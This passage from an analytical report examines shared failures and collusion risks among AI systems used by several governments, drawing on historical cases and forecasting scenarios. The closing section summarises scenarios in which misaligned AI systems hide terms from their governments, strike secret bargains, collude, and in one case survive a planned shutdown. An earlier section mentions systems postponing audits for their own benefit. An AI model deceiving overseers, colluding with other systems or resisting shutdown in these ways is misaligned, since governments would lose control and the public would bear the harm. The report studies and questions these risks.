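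*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues for pooling estimates. In its simulations of hiring, a shared system that combined many independent estimates did best, followed by separate systems, and then by a shared system with only one estimate.

States can pool data in the same way. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that models trained on the same data may all fail on a group of cases that the data happen to omit. Suppose each laboratory record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing an unusual kind of leak, and a system can recognise such leaks only if it has seen one. If all ten systems learn from the same 1,000 records, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them has seen such a leak. If each state collects its own 1,000 records, that chance falls to about 5 in 100,000, but on average three or four of the systems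 still won't have seen one. If the states combine their 10,000 records and train every system on them, the chance that none has seen one is the same, but otherwise all ten have.

The benefit depends on the shared information being accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed an asset's real value more closely as copies of a language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every copy the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the real value as with only random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions. But a false report in a database shared by ten governments could have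 much the same effect.

Copying another state's policy is riskier than pooling evidence, because a state that copies makes no use of its own information. If nine states copy the tenth, all ten fail in 5 per cent of crises. The copies can also look like confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a *conformity bias* in which AI agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. A follow-up by the Gradient Institute (2026), which published the report, warns that people who oversee such agents may mistake this agreement for reliability. Requiring each system to submit its findings before seeing the others', as suggested earlier for laboratory inspections, would also help here.

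### Buying from different suppliers

A state that worries about shared mistakes could buy its system from a company that its neighbours do not use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this idea in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models from five families and five sets of true and false statements. They used *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a statement as true.

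Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, 0.26 compared with 0.36. But the share of false statements that both accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The reason lies in a formula for the chance that two systems fail together, where p and q are their separate failure rates:

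chance that both fail = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and r affects only the second. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, where errors were fairly common, each part contributed about half. Correlation matters more for systems that rarely fail. If two systems each fail 5 per cent of the time, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint failures from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. But if the new supplier's system fails 8 per cent of the time, joint failures rise back to 1.9 per cent, and the state that bought it also has a less reliable system.

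Other measurements suggest that changing supplier does little to reduce shared mistakes. In Chen's tests of 15 leading and cheaper models, the average correlation on a mixture of easier questions was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Among the 15 small models that made numerical estimates, those from the same family were not detectably more alike than those from different families. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers that used the latest models found better applicants than employers that used a random mixture, even though the latest models made more similar errors. A second supplier would still protect a state against an outage at the first.

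Changing how a system works on a problem may also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models turn programming tasks into precise specifications. Using two formal languages instead of one reduced the rate of identical mistakes from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent on another. Gorecki and Hardt found that even rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. Governments could try similar methods cheaply, for example by having one system work from inspection records and another from hospital admissions.

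Another obstacle, according to Ross and colleagues, is that each buyer wants the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with more variety. A state that chose a different but less capable system would bear the whole disadvantage, while its neighbours would share the benefit of having one state that still functioned in a crisis. The same temptation kept states from paying for monitoring stations.

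### Auditing the whole group of systems

Testing one system at a time cannot detect shared failures. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* argues for studying together all the models that affect a person, since a job applicant's prospects depend on every employer's software. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards, which already have the necessary data, to track how similar models' errors are. Ross and colleagues propose auditing whole populations of AI systems for correlation, much as financial regulators monitor risks that many banks share.

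Ten states could give their systems the same set of past crises and count how often one, two or all ten gave bad advice. They would need this count because the average correlation between the systems' errors does not show how often all ten fail together. If that happens on 1 per cent of cases, an audit needs about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Few kinds of crisis have that many well-documented examples, so the states would have to invent some. A system that handles invented cases well may still fail in a real crisis.

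Auditors can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "fewer inspections will increase leaks" and "fewer inspections will not increase leaks". If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, whichever statement is true. In the models' written answers, this method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. It cannot catch cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because auditors who don't know which statement is true can't tell these models from two that are right.

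The results would also be sensitive. A list of cases that all ten systems fail on would help an attacker as much as it would help the states repair them. States might let a trusted auditor run the tests and tell each government only about its own system's failures and how many other systems shared them. As with code inspections, the auditor would have to repeat the tests whenever a state replaced its model.

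## Cases from regulators, markets and shared software

An audit tests AI systems on recorded or invented crises. Officials, banks and software companies have been through real ones. Some of these resemble the failures that governing AI systems might cause, but each is useful only to the extent of that resemblance.

### Officials who side with foreign colleagues

Officials of different governments have often worked together in ways that their leaders neither ordered nor knew about. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (1974) called this *transgovernmental relations*, meaning direct contacts between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. These contacts grow because officials get to know their foreign counterparts, and because departments of one government often want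 different things, so a department that is losing an argument at home can look for help abroad.

One such argument took place in Washington in 1936, over a tax that Canada opposed. The Treasury told the Canadians that it was in charge. But William Phillips, a senior State Department official, told them that his department was trying to kill the tax and that they should wait for the right moment to appeal to President Roosevelt. Nye describes the episode in *Transnational Relations and Interstate Conflicts* (1974). Another State Department official told him that American and Canadian financial officials were so close in the 1960s that "we were often shut out of policy".

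Many of these contacts do good. An American official and a Canadian counterpart worked out a new approach to pollution in the Great Lakes on their own initiative, and it eventually reached the president. *Transgovernmental challenge and response in Scandinavia and North America* (Dickerman, 1976) draws on eighty interviews in five capitals to describe the same kind of politics among Denmark, Norway and Sweden and between Canada and the United States. But Canadian officials told a round table that it would be nearly impossible to catalogue their dealings with American colleagues, according to *Bringing the Transgovernmental In* (Gattinger, 2004).

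Governing systems would have the same kind of contact with their counterparts, but no careers to lose. However, their governments could read all their messages, which is impossible with conversations over lunch.

Keohane and Nye also mention that Canada, Israel, Spain and Nationalist China exploited divisions within the American government. A small state with one clear policy could find an ally inside a large state that was pursuing several policies. Drexler's proposal to divide work among many AI systems has a similar drawback, because it would give a foreign system more potential partners.

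### The Canadian alert of October 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Canada and the United States had a joint air defence command, NORAD, headed by an American. On 22 October, President Kennedy's envoy briefed the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, about an hour and a half before Kennedy went on television to announce a naval blockade. After the speech, the American military asked the Canadian military to put its NORAD units on the same level of alert as the American forces. Ghent (1979), in *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reconstructs what followed.

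Under an informal procedure, the president and the prime minister were supposed to consult each other before such an alert, but had not. Canada's defence minister, Douglas Harkness, and his military chiefs agreed at once that an alert was necessary, but were less sure who could order one. The old emergency handbooks, no longer in use, gave that power to the prime minister and Cabinet, while the new ones, which the Cabinet had not yet approved, gave it to the defence minister. Harkness went to see Diefenbaker, expecting a formality, but Diefenbaker refused to allow an alert until the Cabinet had met the next morning.

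Harkness returned to the chiefs and ordered the alert anyway. He left out the steps that the public and the prime minister would have noticed, such as an official announcement and the recall of men on leave. The head of the navy had already told the Atlantic fleet to get ready for sea, and Harkness approved this some hours later. The fleet tracked Soviet submarines, which freed American ships to move south to join the blockade. The official explanation was that the fleet was repeating a recent NATO exercise.

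The Cabinet met three times over two days without reaching a decision. Diefenbaker and his foreign minister feared that an alert would provoke the Soviet Union. Kennedy did not contact them again during the crisis, so most new information reached the ministers through the military network that had already acted. By the end of the third meeting, three quarters of the ministers supported Harkness. When an opposition member asked in Parliament whether Canadian units were on alert, Harkness replied that "by and large the answer to that question is no". Diefenbaker gave his permission on 24 October, after the United States had put some of its forces on a still higher alert. Harkness later said he never told Diefenbaker that he had already put Canadian forces on alert.

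Much of this account rests on interviews from 1974, and Diefenbaker denied in his memoirs that there had been a secret alert. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre, a university archive, accepts that the military took informal steps to put itself on alert. Gladman and Archambault (2010), in *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, argue that the military chiefs could have raised readiness without the Cabinet's approval, and that the real failure was delay. If they are right, the alert itself may have been within the rules, but Harkness still asked the prime minister, received an answer, and concealed that he had ignored it.

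Ghent concludes that the Canadian military acted on a threat defined by the joint Canadian-American military, to which it felt closer than to its own government. Two governing systems that ran a shared inspection programme for years could also come to share an outlook. But Harkness and the officers believed they were protecting Canada, whereas the systems in the audit game postpone audits for their own benefit. So the case is better evidence that close cooperation can weaken a government's control than that it leads agents to exploit the public.

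Washington also wanted its other NATO allies to go on alert. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused, and only minor air force precautions followed. An alert in Britain would have required a royal proclamation and a call-up of reservists, which nobody could have arranged quietly. Canada's arrangements were still loose in October 1973, when the United States put NORAD on alert again and the Canadian defence minister learned of it hours later. A revised agreement in 1975 provided that Canadian forces would not go on alert at American command.

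### How ratification limits a negotiator

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, also requires public steps before a negotiator can bind a state. A negotiator normally needs *full powers*, a document in which a state names the person who may represent it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not need one. If somebody without authority agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

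Many treaties also require *ratification*, which means that a state is bound only once it gives its final consent after signing. Between signing and ratification, the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Its constitution may require a vote in parliament before it can ratify. The United States, for example, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against it in 1999.

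Full powers name a person, so under the convention as it stands, an AI system could not sign for a state and a minister would have to. This gives the state limited protection, because it cannot easily get out of a treaty that its minister signed without reading. The convention lets a state withdraw its consent if it was mistaken about an essential fact, but not if its own conduct contributed to the mistake.

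Under another rule, a state whose representative ignores a limit on their authority can escape the treaty on that ground only if it told the other negotiating states about the limit beforehand. A government that forbids its system to bargain away laboratory inspections should therefore tell the other governments. Their systems could then check a published mandate before each negotiation, as a diplomat checks full powers.

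Ratification works only if somebody has time to read the agreements. If one state's system reached an agreement every week with each of nine partners, its parliament would receive 468 texts a year. The parliament would probably approve a general framework and let the system settle the details, which could be harmful. The convention's rule against bribery would not help much either, because it lets a state cancel its consent if another negotiating state corrupted its representative, and two systems could trade favours without a bribe from either state.

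Many harmful deals would never reach a parliament. Harkness did not need a treaty to put his forces on alert, and two systems could reduce inspections under powers they already have. Ratification is most useful against a system that tries to commit its state to something new. It can even help a loyal system bargain. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960, a negotiator who can show that parliament would reject a concession has a good reason to refuse it. But ratification takes time, so a program could not give another program an immediate conditional commitment if a parliament had to vote on it first.

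### Bank rules that favoured the same assets

A treaty can also do harm when everybody obeys it. Since 1988, banking supervisors meeting in Basel have agreed on common rules for *capital*, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses. Under the rules in force before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed more capital for assets classed as riskier. Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that this encouraged banks in many countries to buy the same assets. The table below refers to mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a share of the repayments on a bundle of mortgages.

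| Asset worth $1,000 | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Loan to a company | $80 |
| Mortgage on a home | $40 |
| Mortgage-backed security with a good credit rating | $16 |
| US government bond | $0 |

With $40 of capital, a bank could hold one mortgage worth $1,000 or mortgage-backed securities worth $2,500. The preference for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when mortgages went to reliable borrowers. By the mid-2000s, many of the securities contained *subprime* loans to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies still gave these securities the same high grades, so the rules required no extra capital.

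Banks bought the securities with very short loans, often overnight, and used them as collateral. When more mortgage borrowers began to default in 2007, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing the banks' loans. Banks had to sell similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down. Many also used risk models, approved or encouraged by regulators, that called for more selling as prices fell.

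Romano's main evidence is a comparison of banks with investors the Basel rules did not cover. On average, banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and their holdings were more concentrated. The large financial institutions that failed outside the United States were all banks under Basel rules. But banks differed from the other investors in other ways too. For instance, they created many of the securities themselves and held some while looking for buyers.

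Romano accepts that banks might have copied one another anyway. A manager who loses money alongside everyone else is hard to blame, and a government may let one bank fail but not all of them. American regulators could also have demanded more capital on their own, but politicians of both parties wanted to widen home ownership. In a lecture reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), she said that without the common incentive, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S." She was right to hedge, since nobody can observe 2008 without the Basel rules.

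The case for common bank capital rules resembles the prisoner's dilemma over laboratory safety. A country that lets its banks hold less capital helps them compete, while other countries bear some of the cost if those banks fail. A common minimum removes this temptation. Christie's *Basel Under Siege* defends the system partly because its slow, technical procedures can withstand political pressure. Romano considers this slowness a danger, because rules that many countries must agree to change will lag behind new financial products. Both may be right, because slow procedures make it hard to change any rule, good or bad.

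A common minimum does not have to favour particular assets. Romano gives the example of a simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital whatever a bank buys. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes letting countries depart from the Basel rules and experiment within the existing system. The ten states could similarly agree on a limit to how often their laboratories may leak and let each state choose its own inspection methods. A bad method would then be more likely to fail in one state than in all ten.

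The Basel case resembles many governing systems adopting one standard, because all the participants could follow the rules and still fail together. It involved no secret agreement or shared software. The rules were public for twenty years, so publishing a common standard does not guarantee that anyone will notice its flaw in time.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority, which gives researchers an unusually complete record. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues used it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper, to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Because they could not see which stations had bought the software, they looked for stations that suddenly began to act as if they had, such as by changing prices more often and responding faster to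 rivals.

Profit margins at these stations rose by about 9 per cent on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Better demand prediction alone should have helped a lone station too. The increase also began only about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

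Margins might have risen anyway at the stations that bought software. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used how widely a station's brand had adopted the software, which depends more on the head office than on local conditions. Their method could still have been wrong about which stations used the software. They also did not have the programs' code, so they could not check whether the programs punished price cuts, as those in Calvano and colleagues' simulations did.

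This is the closest real-world parallel to the experiments on collusion. Software used by rival sellers seems to have raised prices, apparently without instructions to collude. But each program still served its own principal, as in the simulations. Detecting the effect also took thousands of comparable stations. There are fewer than two hundred states, so a similar effect among their AI systems would probably be harder to detect.

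### The flash crash of 2010

Programs can also do harm without learning anything. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was at one point down about 9 per cent on the day. More than half of that fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered most of it almost as fast. The two American market regulators explained the mechanism in a joint report that September.

A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts whose value followed a share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading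 raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though there were few new buyers.

The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual shares fared worse, because many trading firms' programs had detected something abnormal and withdrawn from the market. With few serious offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges and their supervisors conferred that evening and cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

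An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the cost at about $1 trillion, most of it a fall in market value that lasted only minutes. Older programs had caused similar trouble in the 1987 crash, according to VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*. Many institutions followed strategies that required them to sell after prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further.

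Governing systems that respond to one another within seconds could create the same kind of loop. If two states' systems each tightened border controls whenever the other did, a false report of an outbreak could close the border before any official had read the report. Each system would be following its own instructions, as each program did in the flash crash. But the harm may be harder to notice and reverse than in a market, where anyone can watch the price and an exchange can cancel trades. For example, no authority can undo an infection that spread because of a missed inspection.

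### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the program that checks its customers' Windows computers for signs of an attack. The update made the program look for a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, so it read a part of memory it should not have. Because the program ran inside the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had missed the fault because no previous update had used the 21st item.

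Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time or ran other operating systems were unaffected. But a computer that kept crashing usually could not download the correction, so staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million devices would take about a thousand person-years of work.

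During the outage, airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and some doctors' surgeries in Britain went back to paper. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of the affected systems were running again after ten days. The company later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

One supplier's mistake reached many countries at once because organisations there used the same software, although they had made no agreement with each other. That failure was obvious because computers crashed, but a governing system with a faulty update might keep working and give plausible bad advice without anyone noticing. If ten states installed an update one day apart, a fault that showed within hours would affect only one of them. But if the fault reduced inspections and caused a leak six months later, all ten would have installed it long before.

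### How many governments share a supplier

Governments do not publish a common register of the AI models they use, so nobody can say what share of governments depends on any one company. Announcements reveal some of the deals. Besides its links with Albania and Abu Dhabi, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government in July 2025 on using AI in public services. The following month, it agreed to offer ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 each for a year.

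Those examples show that one company can supply several governments at once, but not how much any of them relies on it. A ministry that uses a chatbot to score bids would find it harder to do without it for a week than an office that uses it to shorten letters. The arithmetic of joint failure implies that even a small shared component can cause most of the simultaneous failures, so a useful register would have to list both each model's supplier and the decisions it is used for.

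Sharing a supplier exposes states to several separate dangers, and a change of contract deals with only some of them.

| Arrangement | Supplier's service stops | Faulty update | Mistake built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states use one company's online service | All lose it | Can reach all at once | All share it |
| Each state runs its own copy of one downloadable model | Each can carry on | Each chooses when to install it | All share it |
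| States use models from different companies | Only some lose it | Reaches only some | Many may still share it |

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when AI agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. They recommend that an organisation first identify what it can control itself and where it depends on shared rules or public infrastructure. For example, a government can demand a contractual right to delay updates, but it needs the other governments' help to find out whether they all plan to install the same update on the same day.

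### Pauses, manual work and human contact

What limited the harm differed from case to case, and so did the speed of recovery.

| Case | What first limited the harm | How soon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Automatic five-second halt | 13 minutes after the large sale began | Most prices within about half an hour |
| CrowdStrike | Supplier withdrew the update | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99 per cent of systems |
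| Bank funding crisis | Central banks lent to banks and to one another | Days to months | Years |

An automatic halt is useful if waiting is safe. If two states' governing systems change a policy more than a set number of times in a day, a rule could return both to the previous policy until officials have reviewed the changes. SIPRI's essay describes such "circuit breakers" in use at AI companies, where they bring in a person once an agent crosses a threshold. Returning to the old schedule would be safe for laboratory inspections, but there may be no safe default during an epidemic, because doing nothing lets the disease spread.

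States would also have to agree on when to pause their AI systems. In 2010, some exchanges slowed trading in a share while others continued, so orders moved to exchanges with even fewer buyers. If one state's system pauses and its neighbour's does not, the neighbour could gain an advantage. A state that expects this will be reluctant to pause first.

Paper records and handwritten boarding passes kept some services going in 2024 because staff still knew how to work by hand. A government that replaces most of its inspectors with an AI system may not be able to rehire them within ten days if the system fails. It could keep a smaller staff to inspect some laboratories by hand every month. Their results would also help check the system when it appeared to be working normally.

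**Human contact.** In December 2007, the Federal Reserve began lending dollars to other central banks, which lent them to banks in their own countries. These loans reached almost $600 billion a year later. In October 2008, six central banks cut interest rates together. Central bankers could act quickly because they already knew one another, through the same kind of network of officials that acted before Canada's Cabinet did in 1962. Rogoff's warning that cooperation among central banks can backfire applies poorly to such an emergency, when the alternative was a collapse in lending.

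During the missile crisis, Diefenbaker phoned Macmillan and learned that Britain was not going on alert, an important fact that had not reached him through the Canadian and American military. Leaders whose AI systems deal with each other every day might likewise need a way to talk that does not depend on those systems, if only to check whether they have both been told the same thing.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, following a summit between the two countries in September 2026. SIPRI's essay describes an incident such a channel might have to handle, in which one state uses an AI agent to attack computer networks and another uses one to defend its own. Both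 agents learn to act more aggressively because it works better, and the conflict escalates although neither government intended it.

A channel between governments helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may also hesitate to report an incident because doing so reveals a weakness in their own system. And two AI agents could escalate within minutes, before officials had found an interpreter. The agents would need to pause automatically before the call, and the officials on the call would need the authority to extend the pause. The officials would also need logs of the incident that the agents could not edit. If each side relied on its own AI system to explain the incident and draft the reply, the officials would mostly be passing messages between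 the two systems.

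## Written scenarios of rival states' AI systems striking a bargain

In two scenarios published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, officials of rival states still meet and sign documents, but their AI systems settle the terms with each other. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictitious American company and a fictitious Chinese one race to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people at every mental task. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) changes that story so that three American companies run close together instead of one leading alone, and a system that its government wants to shut down finds a way to survive.

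### Three bargains

A system is *aligned* if it pursues the aims its developers intended, and *misaligned* if it pursues others. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, which diverge when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, an American system that shows signs of misalignment. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. Researchers later find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and they then build an aligned system. The two endings and the 2026 scenario contain three bargains in total.

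| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| American system | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned | Elara-3, aligned |
| Chinese system | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned | Deep-2, misaligned |
| Third party | None | None | Agent-4, misaligned, used by over a dozen other states |
| Secret terms | A successor that serves both systems' aims | Most of space to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | Half of space to Deep-2, a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3 |
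| Governments that know the terms | None | American | American, at the highest levels only |
| Outcome for people | The successor kills almost everyone in 2030 | Humanity survives, and China's government falls | Humanity survives with a quarter of space, and China's government falls |

In each case, the public sees a treaty that ends an arms race, but the AI systems have privately agreed on how to divide resources. They also design a new system, Consensus-1, to guarantee that division.

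The 2026 version comes closest to a coalition of governing systems, because Agent-4 works for many governments at once. Countries including Brazil, India and Russia first give it minor tasks, and many countries later let it direct drones and missiles.

### Why the systems prefer a deal to a fight

Before the talks in the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent and expect to lose their advantage as Elara-3 improves. If a failed attempt would leave them with nothing, any share of space above about 10 per cent is better for them than a fight. They care little about Earth, so they offer to leave it to Elara-3.

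Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but accepting Earth and a quarter of space may still be better. Suppose that Earth and all of space together are worth 100 points to Elara-3, and defeat is worth nothing. If it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a war is worth 90 points minus the harm from deaths and destruction. If that harm amounts to 30 points, Elara-3 should accept the offer only if Earth and a quarter of space are worth at least 60. They may well be, since a system that represents people could value Earth and the nearest stars far more than distant galaxies. The scenario also assumes that Elara-3 dislikes risk as much as the people it represents do.

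Many other divisions would also be better than war for both sides, so the exact split depends on who can hold out for more. In the slowdown ending, the aligned system is stronger and gets most of space. In the 2026 scenario, the aligned system is again stronger but gets only a quarter, because its opponents threaten enormous harm that it wants to avoid more than they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, the earlier scenario's lead author, comments in the later one that the United States might simply have kept racing and won everything.

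The three-way split also has the same weakness as the deal among the three states that divide a fund by majority vote. Elara-3 could offer Deep-2 60 per cent of space to abandon Agent-4 and keep 40 per cent for itself, which would leave both better off. But Agent-4 could still carry out its threats, which may protect its share.

### What keeps each side from breaking the deal

At first, the misaligned systems cooperate because they need each other. Agent-4 has better research ideas, while its Chinese partner has computing power and a secure position. Each would like to betray the other once it can seize power alone, but neither reaches that point. They also merge much of their work, so that a split would hurt both.

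Dependence cannot secure the later deal with Elara-3, because the balance of power is changing too fast. Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to defeat the others, or they could develop a decisive weapon. Whichever side gained the advantage would have no reason to keep its promise.

The parties therefore turn to physical checks. From January 2028, they shut down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so those chips can no longer train new models. Inspectors from several countries watch the sites, and intelligence agencies look for hidden computers, which they hope make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

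Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a hidden site with 5 per cent of the original computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. A year of cheating would then produce about 18 days' worth of progress at the old pace. That could still be significant, because the worried researchers in *AI 2027* describe years of progress happening in weeks.

The shutdown is too expensive to last, so factories begin to make chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both sides replace their old chips at the same rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why even a partial replacement discourages betrayal. Suppose two equally strong states have each replaced 30 per cent of their chips. A state that broke the treaty would have only 70 per cent of its own strength left. It would face the other 30 per cent, which now enforces the treaty, as well as the other state's full strength, making the odds 70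 to 130.

This protects a weaker state less well. Earlier in the slowdown ending, the American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival. If strength depended only on computing power, the United States could still break the treaty at the 30 per cent stage with odds of 350 to 250. The enforcer would protect China only once both countries had replaced more than 40 per cent of their chips. The parties could narrow this gap by replacing the most important chips first.

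This assumes the designers can build an enforcer that does what they want. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this impossible today but easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. In the 2026 scenario, even the AI systems are not entirely sure they have succeeded. Programs that could prove their commitments to each other would not need a third party, but nobody knows how to produce such proofs for large neural networks.

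### Why governments accept terms they do not know

Safer-4 and Elara-3 tell the White House everything. The misaligned systems tell their governments about the treaty but leave out the division of space. In the 2026 scenario, those governments agree because they think the treaty covers much less than it does, they cannot extract binding promises from systems so much cleverer than they are, and they see few alternatives except war.

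The public treaty is also attractive. In the slowdown ending, it gives both countries practically everything they want. When leaders in the 2026 scenario consider withdrawing, every AI system advises them to stay in. A minister might take this for independent confirmation, although all the systems have an interest in the deal.

American leaders in the slowdown ending know that DeepCent-2 is deceiving China's government, but they would struggle to prove it. American diplomats offer to demonstrate that the system is misaligned if China gives them access to it, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. Lie detectors would not help, because neither side would trust a detector that the other side's AI had built. The White House also has little reason to try hard, since the bargain favours the United States.

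The same agreement can therefore be loyal service to one state and a betrayal of another. A vote in parliament would not reveal the betrayal, because the treaty text is genuine and the secret terms are built into Consensus-1, which enforces it. To find them, a government would need to examine Consensus-1 using people and tools that did not depend on the systems that designed it.

### How much weight the scenarios can bear

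The 2026 bargain depends on at least seven assumptions:

1. Several states rely on AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. Some of those systems have lasting aims that differ from their governments' aims.
3. The systems can contact one another and negotiate in private.
4. All of them prefer some division of resources to a fight.
5. Physical checks hold the deal together until the enforcer is ready.
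6. The enforcer does what its designers intended.
7. Governments install it.

A scenario can show that such steps fit together. Writing this one meant explaining, for instance, how the parties would keep the deal during the year it took to make new chips. But a scenario can't show how likely the steps are. If each of the seven steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a 21 per cent chance. The chance of some bargain would be higher, because other chains could also lead to one.

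The endings of these scenarios are a poor guide to probability because of how they were chosen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. They then based the slowdown ending on the most likely way they could find for people to stay in control, and they call its technical assumptions optimistic. The 2026 scenario ends with the deal succeeding, largely because its author found success easier to model. He considers it plausible that the deal would hold and also plausible that it would collapse into a world war, and he thinks it hard to predict which is more likely.

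Consensus-1's appearance in all three endings does not count as three independent pieces of evidence, because the 2026 author borrowed it from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems. He does not know whether this reflects something about the world or only the limits of his imagination.

Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty in 2026 "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his team runs. The author expects much the same dynamics if the events begin in 2030 or 2035, so the dates matter less than the pace.

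According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many leaders already want to trust it. The 2026 scenario depends more on persuasion, since Agent-4 has to win over leaders whose countries have heard American warnings about it. One reader objected that the scenario also overestimates how much the public and the American government would care about a fatal AI accident. He thought people would forget it within days.

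**Stable aims.** A system whose aims depend on its latest instructions would have no reason to bargain for a share of distant galaxies. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what aims such systems would have, and they think Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent. Today's models show little sign of lasting aims. In the simulated nuclear crises, for example, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently once it faced a deadline, although a system with fixed aims might also adapt to one. The 2026 scenario makes a stronger assumption, that copies of Agent-4 in over a dozen countries keep the same aims whatever their hosts want.

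### AI as a tool inside human institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the scenarios' basic picture. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one. Companies have to turn the model into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

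Narayanan and Kapoor therefore hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so improving a system's design cannot remove them. They think people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not look especially hard. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

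If they are right, the first assumption in the chain fails. A system that advises a government but cannot command its weapons or computers has little to offer another system in a secret bargain.

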